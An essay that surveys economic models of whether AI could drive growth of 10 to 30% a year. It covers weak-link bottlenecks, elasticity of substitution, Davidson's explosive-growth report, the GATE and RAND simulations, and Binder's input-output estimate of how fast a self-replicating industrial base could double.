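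Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP. On that assumption, a decade of 10% growth would require automating roughly all the country's cognitive work at almost no cost and moving office workers smoothly into physical jobs. Even this estimate is a little optimistic, because another third of GDP goes to the owners of machines and buildings, which are harder to move to other uses. If the stock of machines and buildings stayed fixed, making all cognitive work free and doubling the physical workforce would double output, which over ten years is growth of 7.2% a year.

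The gain also happens only once. After the decade, growth would fall back unless AI went on to take over more tasks.

### How much depends on the elasticity

For an elasticity σ between 0 and 1, the two limits are

- workers stay: (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))
- workers move: (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The table shows what share of all work AI would have to make free for 10% annual growth, ignoring any growth from other sources.

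| Elasticity | Ten years, workers stay | Ten years, workers move | Twenty years, workers stay | Twenty years, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 53% | 99.95% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 49% | 99% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 38% | 85% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 25% | 56% | 44% |

If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no limit, because enough of the cheap work can make up for any shortage of the rest.

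Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution measure how easily machines replace workers overall. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, which must be lower because part of the measured flexibility comes from firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

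Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, down from 0.5 in their January 2026 draft. Jones has apparently since lowered it to 0.2. Conversable Economist reports from his latest article that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which is what the first formula gives at 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, also gives his elasticity as 0.2. The same calculation gives a 35% rise at 0.3 and a doubling of output at 0.5. All three figures are calculated as if displaced workers stay idle, which is hard to defend over decades.

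The history of computers is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew. Meanwhile, work that doesn't get cheaper, such as teaching or nursing, takes up a growing share of spending. Economists call this cost disease, or the Baumol effect after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. As the slow industries come to dominate spending, they set the growth rate of the whole economy.

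### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms switch to machines when these become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so automation adds to growth only afterwards, as machines keep improving and people hardly do.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, how far firms had automated them. They put the automated share for American private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

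They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower, again because of cost disease. Better machines would have made the tasks already automated by 1950 so cheap that those tasks accounted for almost none of the economy's costs, and further improvements would have been worth almost nothing.

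The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It becomes 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, the January figure, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms first automate the tasks that use the most labour, and that inventors would have worked just as hard on improving machines even if nobody could put them to new uses. The biggest problem is the automation rate, which ChatGPT estimated, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half as high, the estimate of how fast machines improve relative to people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case.

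The automation rate nevertheless offers another way to see what 10% growth would require. In the model, as long as the share of income going to machines is stable,

growth of output per worker ≈ baseline growth + automation rate / (1 − σ)

where the baseline, growth from all other sources, is about −0.1% a year. With σ at 0.3, a rate of 1.7% gives 2.3% growth. To get 10%, machines would have to take over about 7.1% of the remaining human tasks every year, four times the historical rate. Even the computer industry, the fastest in the data, managed only 4.2%.

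### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Automation could speed itself up because machines also help with research, which produces better machines. Jones and Tonetti build this feedback into a simulation with two main scenarios.

In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. The feedback is strong enough that growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but this takes far longer than a lifetime. The 19% figure is also extremely sensitive to the measure of the feedback's strength, which is set at 0.95. At 0.90, growth would approach 9% instead.

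In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes a real economy. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The best-known model of weak links produces 10% growth within about fifteen years. But the fast scenario starts at 4.2%, about twice the current US growth rate, so the economy is already behind it. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a newer version in which growth reaches 13% (by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor). His working paper of the same name stresses that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones differs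 from people who expect 10% growth soon mainly in how fast he thinks machines will do this.

### Three replies to the weak-link argument

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, argue that Baumol effects are overrated. In GATE, a simulation built at Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then assume that displaced workers can't change tasks, that investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and that developers invest too little because others capture part of the benefit. Growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

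This conflicts less with the weak-link limit than it seems. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. At that value, making 30% of work free raises output by a factor of 1.7 if the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks and 2.5 if they do. An economy growing by 20% a year would reach those levels in three to five years, and would then need more automated tasks or more capital to keep growing that fast. GATE's growth is fast because automation happens quickly and investment is enormous. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they can't fully explain why the simulation's optimal spending on AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the amount announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. They acknowledge that GATE has no explicit model of robotics. They conclude that it is hard to justify confidence either that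 explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen can help with it, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. That would take 31 years at 10% annual growth, and he thinks machines will probably have learned the last tasks by then.

Binder's twentyfold gain comes from the "workers move" formula with an elasticity of zero, the most pessimistic value possible. Jones and Tonetti also discuss an economy in which machines do 95% of the work, but they use the formula in which workers stay. At an elasticity of 0.3, that formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain, while the "workers move" formula would give a 72-fold gain.

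Binder is right that workers will move over thirty years, but it is less certain that they can all do the remaining task. An accountant can learn to carry boxes in a day, but an electrician trains for years, and most people could never become surgeons. The twentyfold figure also assumes that machines and materials keep pace.

The economist's model may also understate how much research would speed up growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. He would also add digital workers, a kind of labour that grows with investment. Both changes would speed up growth in the model, although Coey hasn't built the extended version.

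Money helps remove bottlenecks, but self-driving cars show that it doesn't guarantee quick results. Driving is an obvious bottleneck with a huge reward for whoever removes it, yet Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 robot-car race.

### Physical work as a lasting bottleneck

If AI masters desk work first, the remaining weak links will mostly be physical. Roboticists have long noticed that walking and handling objects, which people find effortless, are hard for machines, while chess and arithmetic are easy. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

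*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), a short preprint, models an economy in which half of the work is physical and needs ten million times as much computing power as the cognitive half. With computing power growing by 22% a year in the model, AI takes over the cognitive half after 11.5 years and the physical half after 92.

Those dates are unreliable. Bara calls his inputs rough estimates, and he gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 operations per second in one place and per year in another, a 30-million-fold difference. The 92 years would also shrink to 27 if computing power doubled every year.

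His growth formula sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1, so once AI has taken over the cognitive half, output grows half as fast as computing power. That is about 10% a year for some eighty years, with people still doing all the physical work. At a lower elasticity, growth would fade as cognitive work became so cheap that more of it added little to output. Physical bottlenecks therefore rule out a long run of 10% growth only if the elasticity is also well below 1.

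Binder doubts that the bottleneck would last. An AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, he argues, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. They have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. These examples show that machines can do skilled physical work when the operator is competent. But operators used them only where a person couldn't be present, so the examples are weak evidence on whether a robot could compete on cost with an electrician in an old house.

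Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Human work would then no longer limit growth, and the elasticity between human tasks would stop mattering, but energy and other resources would still impose limits. The forecast is based partly on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. Those are computer tasks, and extending the trend to physical work is a guess.

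Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, teaching kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring would hold back the construction of more factories. But all of these jobs count towards GDP, so physical output could grow much faster than GDP.

### When physical output and GDP part ways

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of everything people buy, weighted by share of spending. When something becomes very cheap, its share can shrink so much that even very fast growth in its output adds little to GDP growth.

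Suppose people spend a third of their money on physical goods and two-thirds on services that only humans can provide, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Suppose also that robots double the output of goods every year, while the amount of services stays the same.

| Year | Physical output | Real GDP | GDP growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 20% |
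| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.41 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.50 | 0.05% |

After ten years the economy makes a thousand times as many goods, but real GDP is only 50% higher and has almost stopped growing. Goods now account for 0.05% of spending. If people then chose to work 2% less in services, real GDP would fall by nearly 2% that year, even if physical output doubled again.

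The result also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. Output grows to 342 times its initial level by year 10 at year-0 prices, but by less than 0.1% at year-10 prices. American statisticians update the prices every year and link the results, which gives a figure close to the 1.5 in the table.

GDP can also fall because it leaves out free services. If someone stops paying an accountant $500 and gets the same tax return from a free AI system, the $500 drops out of GDP. Unless statisticians treat this as a price cut, they will record a loss of output even though the customer has lost nothing.

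A stall is not inevitable. The table is based on the assumption that people will soon have enough goods, but Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects the owners of automated factories to reinvest most of what they produce. Spending on new machines would then remain a large part of GDP, and measured GDP would include much of the growth. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs.

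## Thirty per cent growth in world output: what the growth models say

The 30% threshold for explosive growth comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. She gave it roughly an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), her colleague Tom Davidson asked whether economics offered good reasons to dismiss so high a probability. He used the top of her range as his threshold.

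The 30% threshold is a round number far above the growth rate any large economy has sustained, and nothing special happens in the models at that rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) refines the threshold by requiring world output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, so a rebound from a catastrophe wouldn't count.

### Two records of past growth

In the data Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, fitted a curve to the whole series and got a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth.

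Roodman's curve implies present growth of about 7%, more than twice the true rate, so Davidson built a version that starts from actual growth. He found that the growth rate has risen by about 40%, on average, each time world output doubled. If this continues, the next doubling takes 23 years at 3.1% growth, the one after that takes 16 years at 4.3%, and growth passes 30% after seven doublings, or 73 years. Davidson's model draws at random from past changes in the growth rate, giving recent ones more weight. Its median date for explosive growth is 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes.

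The other record is much shorter and much better. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration.

Davidson reconciles the two with a feedback loop. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output no longer produced extra people. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could again produce more workers.

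The data on ancient growth are poor. World output may have grown at one slow rate until about 1500 and then moved to a faster one over several centuries, with no general law of acceleration. The best independent evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions cut off from each other for some 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of that match by chance is 1 in 120, but five cases is a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

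### Why growth is steady while labour is scarce

The standard model of production has three ingredients:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

Y is output, K is capital (buildings and equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent a is about a third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because a second set of factories and workers can produce as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines.

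A country can add capital by investing part of its output, but it can't add people that way. If it keeps investing, capital grows faster than labour, each new machine adds less output, and eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out. Growth per person then depends on technology. In the long run it equals the growth of A divided by 1 − a, so technology that improves by 1.3% a year gives 2% growth per person. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theoretical literature, this pattern has lasted partly because scarce labour limits output, so inventors earn most from technology that makes labour more productive.

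New technology requires researchers, and ideas are getting harder to find, so rich countries have needed exponentially more research effort to keep growth constant. With population growth slowing, the same models imply that growth will fall over this century, which Davidson thinks is the most likely outcome if AI doesn't replace human labour. His forecasts of stagnation and explosion come from the same theory, with different assumptions about whether people or AI do the work.

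### Machines that replace labour

Suppose that machines can do everything people do, including building more machines. Labour drops out as a separate input, and new capital no longer runs short of people to operate it. The growth rate of the capital stock, and of output with it, is then

growth = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The world's annual output is now worth about a third of its capital. If people reinvested half of output, and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth would be 0.5 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 12%. The table keeps depreciation at 5% and varies the share of output reinvested and the ratio of output to capital.

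| Yearly output per unit of capital | A fifth reinvested | Half reinvested | Everything reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.7% | 12% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 30% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 70% | 145% |

At today's ratio of output to capital, even an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by slightly less than 30%. If people kept reinvesting only a fifth of output, a fairly normal share in Western countries, full automation would not speed up growth. Explosive growth needs capital that produces much more, relative to its cost, than it does now.

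Today's ratio may even flatter the machines, since it includes the work of the people who use them. Machines that also had to do that work could match it only if robots and AI systems were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate how cheap. They assume that AI workers are as productive as average American ones, that technology stands still, and that depreciation is negligible. Growth then reaches 30% if

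cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output reinvested. For the cost, they take an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. On 2023 hardware, that much computing came to about $15,000, so reinvesting a fifth of output would be enough. In terms of the table, AI workers this cheap would raise output per unit of capital to about 1.5 a year.

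The estimate could be far too high or far too low. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, which is also within the range of expert guesses, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest all its output. But chip prices have been halving about every two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies. They also spread the cost of a chip over three years of use, which is hard to reconcile with negligible depreciation. They calculate that 30% depreciation would double the share of output that must be reinvested to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

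Better technology could also raise growth gradually. If output per unit of capital rose by 2% a year in the half-reinvested case, growth would climb from 12% to 30% in about 37 years. Trammell and Korinek stress that such improvements would raise the growth rate in a fully automated economy, whereas today they mostly keep growth steady.

Land and minerals could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources as a fixed input that earns 5% of income, somewhat above its present share. Long-run growth is then the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05, so if technology improved by 1.5% a year, output would eventually grow by 30% a year. Starting from today's ratio of output to capital, with half of output reinvested, growth would begin at about 13% and take a century to reach 25%.

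Machines could also replace people in making machines but not in making what people consume. Trammell and Korinek show that capital would still multiply, but consumption would grow more slowly. If capital accounts for a third of the cost of consumer goods and services, a capital stock growing by 12% a year raises consumption by only 4% a year. If the work that still needs people limits output more than this example assumes, consumption grows no faster than people's own productivity.

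Trammell and Korinek make one argument that doesn't depend on any breakthrough in AI. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price, ordinary growth will keep raising wages until those machines are worth buying. On this view rapid growth will come eventually, though it could take a very long time, and they give no probabilities.

### When research feeds on itself

So far the machines have only produced goods. If they also do research, extra output pays for more research, which improves technology, which raises output again. Since ideas get harder to find, the question is whether each round of this loop returns more than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu put it into two equations:

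Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^φ

β measures how strongly output responds to more capital, and R is research effort, which a fixed share of output pays for. λ falls below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology in the long run grows by λ/φ per cent a year. Now suppose output rises by 1%. Investment eventually raises the capital stock by 1%, which adds β per cent to output, and research adds another λ/φ per cent. The loop therefore outruns diminishing returns if

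β + λ/φ > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured the decline in US research productivity, and their results imply that λ/φ is about 0.32. Growth therefore accelerates if β is above 0.68.

Today β is about a third, because people must operate the capital. Adding 0.32 gives 0.65, even on the generous assumption that research effort grows as fast as output. This is well below 1, so growth doesn't accelerate by itself. If machines did all the work, β would be close to 1, or 0.95 if natural resources kept a 5% share, and the sum would be well above 1.

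By the same arithmetic, automating research alone may not be enough. If people still did most of the work in factories, shops and hospitals, β would stay near a third and the sum near 0.65, however much research the machines did. Trammell and Korinek similarly find, with a different argument, that automating production reliably raises growth, while automating only research has an uncertain effect that depends on how much of the research can run in parallel.

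A single figure for the whole economy can hide stronger feedback loops within it. Suppose that a 1% improvement in computer chips leads to further improvements of 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software, and that a 1% improvement in software leads to further improvements of 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips. Neither technology can sustain its own progress alone, but if both improve by 1%, each then improves by another 1.1%, and progress accelerates. In 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek built a growth model around such a network of innovations.

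Growth could meet the condition and still accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice for generations, if the sum were barely above 1. In the models Davidson studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after cheap robots could do all human work, although he expects the real delay to be shorter. The value of 0.32 also comes from an economy in which people do the research. It could be higher for machines that share everything they learn, or lower if experiments still take as long as they do now.

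Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself. The equations imply weak feedback as long as people still do most of the work in production, so the finding is stronger evidence against an explosion already under way than against a later one. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier looked for early signs of explosive growth in the wider economy. He ran seven tests on American data up to 2014, such as whether capital's share of income was rising fast enough. Five pointed away from explosive growth, and the other two suggested it would arrive only around 2100. His data stop years before the first large language models, but Davidson still took the results as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040.

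### Davidson's probability and how others quote it

In the main text, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that such AI would then cause explosive growth. His best guess, which he gives in an appendix, is about 30%.

He builds the 30% in steps. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top professional could do remotely. If it arrives, he sees an 80% chance that growth theory is right about the consequences and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck gets in the way, for a combined chance of 60%. Multiplying that by 45% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from some other cause brings the total to about 28%.

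Erdil and Besiroglu quote the figure as a 30% probability conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. In the appendix, however, the conditional probability is 60%, and the 30% already allows for the chance that such AI is never developed. If 30% were the conditional figure, Davidson's overall probability would be only about 14%.

None of these numbers is firm. Davidson says that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. His best guess is also for a demanding event, in which output *per person* grows by more than 30% a year for more than ten years. He gives slow growth a probability of about 40%, which is higher than his probability for explosive growth.

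Economists who forecast growth to 2100 have been far more sceptical. Davidson cites a 2018 survey in which the experts' average forecast for growth per person was 2.1% a year, and none gave even a 10% chance to an average above 6%. But these were forecasts of the average over the whole period, and an average below 6% could still include a late explosion in growth. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten years at 30% average out at 5.1%. The experts probably weren't considering that possibility, since nobody had mentioned AI or the long-run growth record to them.

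### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu, both at Epoch AI when they wrote, think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They expect growth to come from the research loop, a rapidly growing digital workforce, and a one-off jump in output as AI quickly takes over many tasks. That jump could push growth above 30% for a while, even if growth later fell back.

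The weak-link formula gives the size of the jump when displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the change took less than about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this driver least, partly because doing so many tasks at almost no cost would require an enormous supply of computing. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

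They then go through nine counterarguments and conclude that none of them rules out explosive growth. The table gives their verdicts on six.

| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to be global and last for decades while AI gets cheaper |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold first |
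| Automation is slow | Unlikely | It should take 30 to 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely | It would have to leave around a quarter of tasks to people |
| Research is harder than it looks | Very unlikely | A growing digital workforce might be enough without it |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past revisions to GDP show little systematic error |

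The other three objections are that people will prefer goods and services made by people, that earlier technologies didn't speed up growth, and that physical limits will stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI able to replace workers flexibly would matter far more than earlier inventions such as information technology. They also complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom say how much growth those limits would allow.

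They use a historical example to argue that regulation would not be a lasting obstacle. Britain once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but between the 1780s and the 1840s smugglers often took out people, machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually gave up the bans. The example only partly supports their view, because smuggling took decades to spread the technology, and keeping growth below 30% would take a delay of roughly that length. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, for example, is growth of only 12% a year.

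Resource limits seem a more serious obstacle than the verdict suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu first use past bottlenecks to estimate a 40% chance that a new one appears before growth rises tenfold. They then lower the estimate because people have built on only about 1.5% of the habitable land and use a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This shows that land and energy wouldn't run out for a while, but not that anyone could expand their use by 30% a year. The best evidence on how fast that could happen is China, which managed about 15% in its fastest years while copying methods that others had developed.

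If AI is too unreliable to do some tasks, those tasks could sharply limit growth. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were a third, automating the rest would raise output eightfold. That amounts to only eight years of explosive growth at 30% a year, and if the change took twenty years, growth would not be explosive at all.

If the six counterarguments in the table were independent and each had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this calculation because the objections are not independent. Several of them become more likely if tasks are hard to substitute for each other. The true figure is therefore lower, but still well above 10%.

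### Two simulations that disagree

Epoch AI's GATE simulation combines much of this theory. Potlogea and Ho don't believe its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027, and present it instead as a source of qualitative lessons. One lesson is that growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of all tasks. GATE includes no general improvement in technology, so its growth comes from investment and a growing supply of AI labour.

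Investment is the least realistic part of GATE's results. An ideal planner in the model would spend 24% of world output on AI in the first year, and still 15% when the model includes uncertainty about how far automation can go and developers who capture only part of the benefits. The $755 billion that the five largest spenders plan for 2026 is less than 1% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may see something the model lacks. They reject two confident positions, that the chance of explosive growth this century is below 1% and that it is above 99%. Few people would disagree with the wide range in between, although Potlogea and Ho think many economists are close to its lower end.

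A simulation from the research organization RAND gives much lower numbers for AI that replaces workers completely. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any human job, do research and multiply. Annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

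The 3.8 points are the difference between two futures with AI. AI tools add only about 0.2 points in Tool World, so the gain over a future without AI would still be only about 4 points. The gain is small partly because Sytsma's agents need computing hardware, and society invests between 0.3 and 10% of output in it. By comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would do best to spend 14% of output on AI workers. The number of agents that a given amount of computing can support is also very uncertain, and Sytsma varies it a thousandfold between runs. Many runs have too few agents to matter much before 2045. Investment in computing and the number of agents per unit of computing explain more of the variation in growth than anything else in the model.

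Agent World's lead over Tool World also depends on a sharp threshold in AI agents' share of the research workforce. When the share is above 90%, Agent World grows at least 15 percentage points faster by 2045 (25 points in the report's summary), but when it is 10 to 50%, the benefit is marginal. In about 2% of runs Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, and in a few its economy ends up orders of magnitude larger, which pulls up the averages. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy about twice as large as Tool World's after 20 years, but Sytsma's average is three to four times as large, depending on the passage.

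RAND's result is consistent with the theory of explosive growth. Sytsma's model contains the same feedback loops, but in most runs there is too little computing power and time for them to take hold.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

Some economists doubt the whole approach. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model) reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, and the two then exchanged replies. He called 30% growth "very unlikely" and first objected to the historical argument that growth has risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%. That ratio depends entirely on the starting point, since the rise is a hundredfold from 0.03% and infinite from zero. He argues that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

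Davidson replied by imagining a debate in 1600. An economist who reasoned like Jones would have ruled out 3% growth because growth had risen by at most 0.3 percentage points, and would have been wrong. Davidson agreed that the exact ratio is fragile and relied on it less afterwards. His reply counters anyone who dismisses 30% growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

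Benjamin Jones also considers what 30% annual growth would mean in practice. Over 25 years, it would make people roughly a thousand times richer, by his rounding. Americans today are about a hundred times richer than people at the edge of starvation, so the world would have to repeat all the gains in human history ten times over within a generation. Such growth would require new kinds of equipment almost everywhere, and owners of the old equipment and workers whose skills had lost their value would fight to stop it.

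Davidson replied that much of the increase wouldn't need new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level of consumption would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. He thought this would need little new infrastructure, which is hard to believe, because a hundred times as many large houses and private flights would need a vast amount of construction even if every design already existed. Some of what the rich buy is also naturally scarce, such as a house on a particular stretch of coast.

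Davidson's argument is stronger for services. AI systems could give everyone excellent medical advice, teaching or legal help without new buildings, and could guide less skilled workers through difficult manual jobs. He concedes that such services would count for less in GDP as they became plentiful, but expects output to rise substantially first.

Jones's remaining objection is that more machines can't remove some bottlenecks. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million extra cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make the traffic worse. Faster travel would take a new invention, and inventions need experiments as well as ideas. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait years for someone to build it. In the equations, such delays lower λ/φ and weaken the research loop. They would do less to stop growth from cheap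 AI workers and a multiplying stock of machines, because that growth needs no new science once the machines exist.

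## An automated industry that doubles its output every year

Growth models usually treat all buildings and equipment as a single quantity, so their forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain number, the yearly output of a dollar's worth of capital. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) replaces that number with data on nearly 400 American industries. The title refers to accelerating growth of physical production once automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, finds that factories and machines could copy themselves about once a year if labour were no constraint, even with 2017 production methods.

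### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table is a set of official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. The row for steel, for instance, lists how much steel carmakers, builders and machine shops each bought in a year. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points.

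The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind can grow. The economy reaches this rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. In a made-up example with two industries, steelworks make steel, machine shops turn the steel into machines, and robots do all the work for free.

- One machine in a steelworks makes two tonnes of steel a year.
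- One machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year and uses up two tonnes of steel.
- One machine in ten wears out each year.

With 100 machines, growth is fastest when half are in each industry. The 50 in the steelworks make 100 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the 50 in the machine shops need to make 50 new machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, which leaves a net gain of 40 and a growth rate of 0.40 a year. With 80 machines in the steelworks, the other 20 can make only 20 new machines a year, and the growth rate drops to 0.10. The rate is also 0.10 with 80 in the machine shops, because the steelworks then make only enough steel for 20 new machines.

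For many industries the calculation needs matrices:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. A x is the materials the industries use up, D x is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B x is the stock of buildings and equipment they need. To grow at rate g, they must add g B x to that stock every year. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and that rate is the von Neumann growth rate. In the example, making m machines a year takes a stock of 2m machines, of which 0.2m wear out each year. So m = 0.2m + 2gm, which gives g = 0.40.

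These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 1.7 years in the example.

### From the American tables to a doubling time

Binder started with the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, and could use 398 of the 402 industries they cover. He added official figures for the buildings and equipment each industry owns and for how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for buildings. He also counted the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry relies on. Assuming that labour is free and factories run their present hours, he gets a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 14 months.

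That is about twice the 28% a year that an economy with today's ratio of output to capital would reach if it reinvested all its output. One reason is that Binder counts about $34 trillion of capital, while American fixed assets, including housing, total roughly $50 trillion. The mix of industries also changes. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of 1.1%, construction nearly 20% instead of 4.7%, and basic metals 6.7% instead of 0.6%.

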